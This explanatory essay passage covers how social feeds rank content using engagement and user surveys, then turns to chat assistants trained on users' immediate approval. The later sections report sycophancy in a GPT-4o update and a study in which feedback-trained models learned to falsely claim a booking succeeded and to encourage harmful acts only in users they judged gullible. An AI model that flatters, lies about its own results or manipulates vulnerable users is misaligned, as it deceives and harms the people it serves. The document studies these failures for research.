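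Tweets from the engagement feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger, as mentioned earlier, and 0.24 SD more hostility toward the reader's or the author's political opponents than tweets from the chronological feed. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the engagement feed's tweets, people felt 0.17 SD worse about the other political side. They also felt angrier and, to a smaller extent, happier. The language model GPT-4 rated the same tweets and gave similar results, so the higher anger ratings didn't come only from readers' own reactions.

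Participants rated tweets in the engagement feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 SD, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's ranking seems to have served people tolerably well on most subjects but badly on politics. Participants could report their dissatisfaction within minutes of reading a tweet, so the proxy explanation fits this mismatch better than the delay explanation.

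The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national survey). The audit covered only one point in time, so it can't show whether the worse feelings about opponents lasted.

### A feed rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, −1 if the person did not, and 0 if the person was indifferent. They kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets, breaking ties at random.

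The rebuilt feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. Some of that follows almost by definition, because people tend not to ask for more of what has just upset them. Nearly all of the reduction in hostility, however, came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common.

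Suppose a Democrat is shown twenty tweets, including three that insult Democrats and three that insult Republicans. If she rejects the first three and keeps the rest, her feed has half as many insults, but all of them are aimed at people she already dislikes. Consistent with this, Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the engagement feed and the rebuilt one in how readers felt about either side.

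Milli and colleagues avoided much of the problem by putting the less hostile tweet first when two had the same score, instead of choosing at random. In their supplementary analysis, this greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The tie-breaking rule has a lot of influence because there are only three possible scores, so ties are common. A real platform could also choose from thousands of tweets, including civil ones from political opponents, which may have been rare among these twenty.

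### Using a product and wishing it did not exist

Researchers who ask people about a tweet take it as given that those people are on Twitter. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; final version 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked more than 1,000 American college students what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them, first if everyone else kept using the platform and then if everyone else stopped.

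Students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told them that a randomly drawn offer might be carried out if their answer implied they would accept it. Next, students imagined that the other participants at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they said whether they would pay to have every participant's account deactivated, including their own, or would need to be paid to accept it.

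| Average value to current users of four weeks of access | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone else stays | $55 | $47 |
| Others have been asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The negative values mean that the average user would pay for everyone to leave the platform. About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence on their campus.

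These answers look contradictory, but they use different comparisons. The researchers' model connects them:

value of using it while others do = value of its existence to a user − value of being left out

If a campus without TikTok counts as zero, the average user is $24 worse off when they and everyone else use it, and would be $79 worse off as the only person without it. Using TikTok therefore leaves the user $55 better off than quitting alone, so it is the sensible choice, though the user would prefer that nobody had it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can arise even when people have self-control and judge their own interests correctly.

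A platform can also make people who don't use it worse off. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief, reports that 83% of students who didn't use TikTok would pay something to have it deactivated on campus. Among users who wanted the platform gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

Jonathan Stray, who helped run the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, argues in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are getting something out of it. The students' answers are compatible with that, though part of what they get may be relief from a problem the product created.

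The exact shares are less certain than the general pattern. When asked directly, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without TikTok, although 60% put a negative value on it. For Instagram, the direct question gave the higher figure, 57%. Students were also valuing a mass deactivation they had never experienced, and those asked about Instagram thought it only about 45% likely to happen, on average. The researchers ran the same experiment with map apps and found a large positive value, so the method doesn't always produce negative values. But some students' answers may reflect a disapproval of TikTok that they wouldn't feel toward maps.

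Like the deactivation experiments, this experiment tested the whole platform, so it doesn't show how much the ranking contributes to the trap. It does show a weakness of asking about one video at a time, because a student could truthfully call every video satisfying and still wish TikTok would disappear from campus.

### From a few answers to everyone's score

Large platforms have used surveys in their rankings for years. They ask a small random sample of viewers about an item, train a model to predict the answers from behaviour and other data, and run the model on everyone, including people who have never seen a survey. The prediction then becomes another term in the score:

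score = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ + w × (predicted survey answer)

Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues already used surveys about individual items.

YouTube has been doing this since January 2017, according to Arab News. It asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. YouTube says it keeps some answers out of training so that it can check the model's predictions against them.

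In a hypothetical example, a viewer would watch a celebrity gossip video for 20 minutes and a cookery lesson for 10. The viewer has a 30% chance of giving the gossip video four or five stars, and an 80% chance of rating the lesson that highly. Ranking by watch time puts the gossip video first. Expected valued watchtime multiplies each watch time by the chance of a high rating, which gives 6 minutes for the gossip video and 8 for the lesson, so the lesson ranks first.

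YouTube doesn't say how much weight it gives the surveys relative to clicks and watch time, which its system also uses. The Mozilla Foundation has argued that the company still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing. According to YouTube's help page, the recommender aims to maximize "long-term viewer satisfaction", but a star rating for the last video measures a much more immediate reaction.

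The predictions are also weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predicted answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real ones. If both follow bell curves, choosing the better half of a set of posts by people's real answers raises the average answer by 0.8 standard deviations, while choosing by such predictions raises it by only 0.16. Milli and colleagues' rebuilt feed used the real answers, so a platform using predictions would achieve less with the same twenty tweets. With a larger pool, the platform could be more selective. Picking the top 1% of posts by the same predictions would raise the average by about 0.53 standard deviations, provided the predictions are as accurate at the extremes as elsewhere.

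### Facebook's question about interests

Facebook has used several survey questions, including whether a post is "worth your time". Cunningham and colleagues report that views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test when Facebook ranked political posts partly by how people would answer that question. Facebook also has "show more" and "show less" buttons, and Meta has acknowledged that people sometimes like a post and then ask for fewer posts like it.

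Meta asks viewers of Reels, Facebook's short videos, how well a video matches their interests. The company's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) compares the old rules for guessing viewers' interests with a model trained on their answers.

| | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
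| Share of real matches found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test were real matches. Always answering "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rules. The survey model is clearly better, though more than a third of the matches it predicts are wrong.

Meta gives a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demotes those with low predicted interest. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also reports better retention, but doesn't say how large the gain was or how long the test ran.

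The result suggests that a company can listen to users without losing engagement. It is less informative about the incentive explanation, because every use of the model that Meta describes raised retention. Outsiders can't tell whether Meta would have kept a survey that made people happier with their feeds but less likely to return. The survey question also covers only how well a video matches a user's interests, so a man trying to give up gambling might truthfully answer "a great deal" about a casino video.

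### Choosing the question

Researchers at Meta directly compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). They collected almost 200,000 answers in 18 countries and gave each answer to a model that already predicted, from people's behaviour, whether they would return the next day.

| Question added to the model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
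| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| Does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

Knowing whether people thought a video was worth their time didn't help predict retention. Their answers did correlate (0.63) with answers about how likely they were to return. But a company that chooses its survey question by how well it predicts retention will choose the one about returning, and someone who can't put their phone down might well answer "very likely".

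Bakhshi and colleagues added the third question to a live ranking. A model predicts the probability that a person would say they were likely to return. Videos with a probability above 0.76 get a fixed bonus, those between 0.38 and 0.76 keep their score, and those below 0.38 get a penalty that grows as the probability falls. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by about 0.03%, only just distinguishable from no change. Reports and "not interested" responses fell by more, roughly 1% to 3%, so even ranking by a question aimed at retention can remove some posts people dislike. They say their results don't establish longer-run value to users.

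Small differences in wording also change the answers. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had often found that people answered differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. People also rate nearly everything four or five out of five, which is why YouTube once offered a scale running from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

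A company can use this sensitivity to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask users whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Facebook's purpose was to justify demoting bad posts, but a company could search in the same way for a question that makes its most profitable posts look good.

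### Quality signals and retention

Besides surveys, another alternative to engagement is a quality signal, which scores the item itself regardless of who is looking at it. Human raters might judge whether an article is informative, or software might detect clickbait. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they approach the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." An engagement ranker would promote such posts unless something else in the score counted against them.

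Workshop participants generally believed that many quality signals raise long-run retention. The best public evidence is the Facebook and YouTube tests described earlier, in which the effect on activity after a few weeks later reversed. Two tests, one from a leaked document and the other from an executive's account, are weak evidence for a general rule, but they do show that a company can have a commercial reason to demote posts that people click on.

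Another signal is whether an item appeals to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be much higher quality. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested a ranker based on a similar idea and found no clear effect from that ranker alone.

Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their item surveys was associated with retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this association. Meta's two reports now provide some, though only over short periods.

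On this evidence, engagement shouldn't be discarded. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38% fewer tweets a day than other users. Some of the extra tweets that the other users saw were presumably worth reading.

### The Knight-Georgetown proposal

The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to optimize for "long-term user value", which it defines by people's considered, forward-looking preferences. It ranks the evidence of these preferences that a platform could use, starting with settings and controls, because people use them to state what they want. If those are missing, the accounts someone chooses to follow may indicate a lasting preference. Surveys, and predictions based on them, can fill the remaining gaps, and small groups could also deliberate at length about what makes a good feed.

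The top two sources both have problems. Cunningham and colleagues report that most controls are used by only a few percent of users. On Instagram, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. Either figure could be mistaken for what users prefer. In the X experiment, the ranked feed changed whom people followed, so a list of followed accounts partly reflects the algorithm's earlier choices.

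The institute's rules for defaults deal with some of this. *Better Feeds* would require platforms to offer at least one feed designed for long-term value and to make it the default for minors. A platform that doesn't know enough about what minors value would have to give them a non-personalized feed. Companies would publish their ranking weights, their measures of long-term value, and the independently audited results of the year-long holdout experiments. The institute's model bill, quoted in *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, also requires platforms to take all reasonable steps to follow people's stated preferences.

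Outside surveys of regret and lost self-control provide a check on companies that write the question, train the model and report the result, since such a company can do well on its own measure while its users become unhappier. But a single regret figure is hard to interpret. If 30% of users regret their time on a platform, the cause may be the ranking, or it may be the friends and habits that would keep them there under any ranking. Asking the same question of people with the old and new rankings in a holdout experiment would help separate these causes. Someone in a product market trap might also report no regret because using the platform was their best available choice, so the survey should ask whether people wish the platform didn't exist.

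### Few answers, given early

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou shows surveys on about 0.5% of video views, and that people respond to fewer than 2% of those surveys. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, or less than one every 50 days for someone who watches 200 videos a day. Li and colleagues had to give the survey data its own part of the model, because the far more plentiful data on clicks and watch times would otherwise have swamped it.

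People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Meta adjusts for this by giving more weight to answers from the kinds of people who respond less, but this only corrects for traits the company records, such as age or how often someone visits. People too absorbed to stop scrolling may be the least likely to answer, and the weighting can't correct for that unless Meta measures how absorbed they are.

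Kuaishou's survey question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", can appear after seven seconds of viewing. Its engineers wanted an immediate reaction, and they saw it as a good sign that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the video. Some agreement is reassuring, but a survey that agreed perfectly with engagement would add no information. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) goes further and uses such answers to approximate true satisfaction when evaluating a ranking. Neither approach can detect harms that occur after the viewer answers, such as a bad night's sleep.

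Some surveys ask about a longer period. Meta has asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they experienced bullying, nudity or other problems in the past seven days, and in 2020 Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe. General satisfaction is much harder to change. Facebook's 2018 ranking change raised the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating by 0.5% in one test, but the company's other surveys that year found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. An internal document described such measures as too noisy for everyday decisions.

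People also can't report an effect they haven't noticed. A woman who has slept a little worse each month may blame her job. A company can partly get around this by asking users how they sleep, without mentioning the feed, and comparing the answers of randomly assigned groups after a year. The comparison can reveal the feed's effect even if users don't know the cause.

That doesn't work if the feed has changed the standard by which she answers. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the recommender that shifted people's tastes the most also scored best when judged by the tastes they ended up with. YouTube acknowledges a version of the problem, saying that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. It uses human evaluators to demote such videos whatever the viewer's rating, which can work for claims that evaluators can check. They would find it harder to judge whether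 a man who now watches four hours of football clips a night, and gives them all five stars, was better off before.

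## Chat assistants trained on users' immediate approval

People who rate a chatbot's reply also do so before most of its consequences have arrived. Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT partly on such ratings. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains the model to write more replies like it. Some developers also use reactions from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. If a man asks whether to quit his job and likes the answer, his approval can become training data, but nobody records how he is doing a year later.

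### The comparison with feeds

In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Google researchers Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) call this reliance on immediate preferences "alignment myopia". They worry about effects that build up with repeated use, such as fading skills, emotional dependence and less patience with other people. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose use of AI made them more productive at first but gradually eroded their expertise, a loss that ratings of single answers couldn't have revealed.

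Denton and colleagues treat recommender feeds as a precedent for chat assistants. Recommender companies moved from clicks and views to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention. Denton and colleagues say that, despite some wellbeing surveys and nudges, measuring long-term wellbeing and optimizing for it remains an open problem. They see similar obstacles for assistants. Studies that follow people for months are hard to run on a large scale, many things besides a chatbot affect a person's life, and the results tend to arrive after the developer has finished the model.

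This precedent offers stronger evidence about measurement than about harm. Denton and colleagues describe addiction, echo chambers and weaker relationships as well-documented risks of feeds, but experiments that changed the feeds' ranking have mostly found small effects on attitudes and no clear effect on wellbeing. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) also blames systems that learn from people's quick reactions, but acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health.

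A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, but an assistant writes its own replies, so training can change what it tells people. Many of an assistant's ratings also come from paid raters, who aren't affected by the advice.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

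OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model update increased sycophancy. The company trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, much as a feed combines weighted predictions. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

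In a hypothetical example, someone shows the assistant a poor business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest reply. If the company adds the thumbs signal with a weight above 0.75, training favours the flattering reply, even though the main signal hasn't changed.

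The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users seemed to like it. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

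In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But a poor proxy explains the problem better than delayed harm does, because the flattery was visible in the replies and some testers had sensed a problem before the launch. A longer A/B test that counted the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might still have shown good results.

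OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs data contributed. But other evidence suggests that users' reactions reward a pleasing tone more than accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained on a million conversations to predict which of Meta AI's messages would get a "love" reaction. The researchers found that the messages it scored highest were often warm farewells, and that it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones. They thought it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

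### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a developer trains a model hard on users' approval. For ethical and practical reasons, the researchers used other language models to simulate the users. They started with a small, already safety-trained model, collected the simulated users' positive and negative ratings, retrained the model on those ratings, and repeated the process.

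In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing. They rated it well if it agreed, so it learned to encourage them.

Few real people would reward a therapist for that, so Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users respond this way. The model learned to recognize those users and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The descriptions of these users included a hint that they were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed it.

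Harm concentrated in a small share of users barely changes the average. If an assistant worsened the wellbeing of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation, a trial would need about 40,000 people per group to detect it. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often showed little change.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. With this filtering, the assistant in the booking task stopped lying but learned to talk people out of their trips instead, which is harder to recognize as a problem.

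This assistant learned manipulation in conversations of only one or two exchanges, whereas the recommenders in simulations of user tampering needed a long horizon. The experiment shows that training can produce manipulative strategies when some users reward them, but it doesn't show how many real users do.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might be undermining people's judgment or control over their lives. Examples included confirming that someone was being persecuted and scripting personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for this kind of harm, but conversations with more potential for it got higher approval ratings. This is a correlation, and the study measured the potential for harm, not what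 happened to people afterward. Still, a developer that trained an assistant on those ratings alone would risk rewarding conversations that could undermine users' judgment or control.

### Ratings given in hindsight

If people rate too early, a developer could let them see the consequences before they rate. Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes unethical, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating them. After a conversation, a language model simulates what the user would decide and how it would turn out. The evaluator sees this outcome before judging the conversation.

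Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. At the end of the chat, an assistant that falsely says one model has 8K might get five stars, while an honest assistant might get three. Once the evaluator sees in a simulation that the customer has bought the wrong television, the false answer drops to one star, below the honest one. The simulated outcome doesn't depend on how the assistant described the product, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes.

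Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants both ways, using a language model in place of human evaluators. They then tested the assistants with 200 people in an imaginary shop.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
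| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at satisfaction right after the chat would have seen almost no difference between the assistants.

In this shop, though, the evaluators lacked information more than time. Anyone who read the existing table of product features would have known that the assistant was lying. There is no such table for how a year's conversations affect someone's friendships, so a simulator would have to predict the effects from the same disputed studies that people have. Liang and colleagues' method removes the assistant's incentive to mislead the evaluator, even if the simulator makes mistakes, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody has. They acknowledge that consequences with complicated causes over long periods would need more elaborate simulations.

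### Trials of prolonged chatbot use

Several recent trials have followed people for weeks. In the largest, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each person to one.

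After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those developers usually train on, overstate people's long-term approval. But the warm versions were still ahead after a month, so a developer that waited and asked the same question would still have preferred them. Warmth also left people 6 points sadder when conversations ended and didn't improve their wellbeing, which the developer would have learned only by asking a different question.

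About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependence. Around a quarter might show this pattern if wanting and liking each changed at random, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one.

The warm versions' effect on emotional health was close to zero, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.05 SD. People assigned to discuss emotional subjects were 0.06 SD worse off than those assigned to discuss politics. This difference is as large as the effect of leaving Facebook in the 2020 study, but it may only mean that talking about politics helped more. The emotional group was no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot just once, but the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people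 between the two studies.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Their three-week trial had 1,364 American participants, some of whom discussed personal problems every other day with either a sycophantic assistant or a neutral one. People felt better after talking to the sycophantic assistant and found it more helpful. But by the end they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale versus 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. They spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants who tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

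Part of this apparently delayed effect may be detectable sooner. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant made people expect that a friend or partner would take more effort to understand them. A developer that asked users about this on the first day would have had a warning that was missing from satisfaction ratings.

The evidence that heavy use harms people is weaker. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a companion service,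 for about a year and found that using it for companionship predicted lower wellbeing. That study wasn't an experiment, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants returned for the second survey.

Chatbots can also help. In a six-week trial, *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students given an app designed to support wellbeing finished with positive feelings 0.33 SD higher than the control group's, and their loneliness fell faster. However, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a trial in which texting a chatbot every day relieved loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. The two people in each pair had met briefly before they began texting.

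Personalization is central to feeds but has had modest effects in chat assistants so far. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants with and without personal information about 992 users. Over five days, most changes in how people saw the assistant came from using it repeatedly, whether or not it was personalized.

Ibrahim's and Kirk's trials most resemble the ranking experiments on feeds, because every participant uses an assistant and the researchers vary how it behaves. But the researchers deliberately made their assistants warm or sycophantic. No trial described here compared weeks of using a model trained on thumbs-up ratings with weeks of using one trained without them. The case against training on these ratings therefore combines evidence that approval can reward flattery with separate evidence that flattery can do modest harm.

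### Is judging easier than producing?

Many researchers hope that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves because judging an output is easier than producing it. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a finished one. If this holds generally, a developer can train an assistant on human judgments of work that no human could do.

Feeds give some reason to doubt this hope. Facebook built its 2018 ranking much faster than it learned how the ranking affected politics. Software can detect within seconds whether someone watched a video, but researchers haven't settled how much feeds harm their users, even with studies of thousands of people.

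This doesn't strictly refute the claim that judging is easier than producing. An engineer who set out to build a feed that improves people's lives would have to know what improves them, which is at least as hard as judging a finished feed. But training doesn't require that knowledge, because it produces whatever scores well on the available signal. Even if judging is easier, supervision therefore depends on whether people can judge accurately enough, and soon enough, to train on their answers.

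In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe this as a credit-assignment problem. If someone has 300 conversations with an assistant in a year and ends up more isolated, it is hard to say which replies were responsible, so training tends to rely on the plentiful feedback that follows each reply. Sometimes no single reply is at fault. Anderson and colleagues imagine a person who keeps asking about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. Telling them once not to overthink it is reasonable, but weeks of such reassurance may keep them from facing the truth, even though a perfect judge of individual replies would approve each one.

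Defenders of current methods can argue that trained raters and written principles differ from clicks. A rater can follow instructions to penalize flattery, and an assistant usually knows nothing about the rater, so it can't exploit that person's particular weaknesses as it might a user's. Williams and colleagues accept this advantage. OpenAI's experience also supports it, since the company's main signal had apparently limited sycophancy until the update weakened that signal. Some developers also use Constitutional AI, which trains models to follow explicit principles and deals well with faults that are visible in a reply. Denton and colleagues object that such methods still generally judge replies in isolation, so they would miss the harm in Anderson's example.

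Developers can also test an assistant before releasing it, and in some ways this is easier than testing a feed. Researchers can give two groups fixed versions of a model that differ in one respect, as Kirk and colleagues did, without a recommender learning different things about each group. This advantage is smaller if the assistant remembers its users. A large company can also easily run trials of three or four weeks with one or two thousand people, but year-long trials are harder to fit between updates. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so the results of a year-long test would have applied to a model that the company had already replaced several times.

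Another reply is that some harms from feeds didn't come from a failure of judgment. Facebook's 2018 user surveys and Project Mercury both gave the company early signs of harm, and Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend one fix to the ranking if it reduced engagement much. People had already identified at least part of the harm in such cases, so better judgment alone wouldn't have removed it. The feeds' record is therefore weaker evidence against human evaluation than it first seems, but it also shows that developers may not act on the results of their evaluations.

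Anderson and colleagues see similar commercial pressures on assistants, because usage-based prices and retention targets reward continued use even when people would be better off using them less. They want developers to offer an optional mode trained and tested for long-term wellbeing, with follow-up surveys of users who consent. People could choose whether the assistant challenges them, and could overrule it when it does. This addresses much of the worry about paternalism, but few people may turn such a mode on, just as few Instagram users chose to hide like counts.
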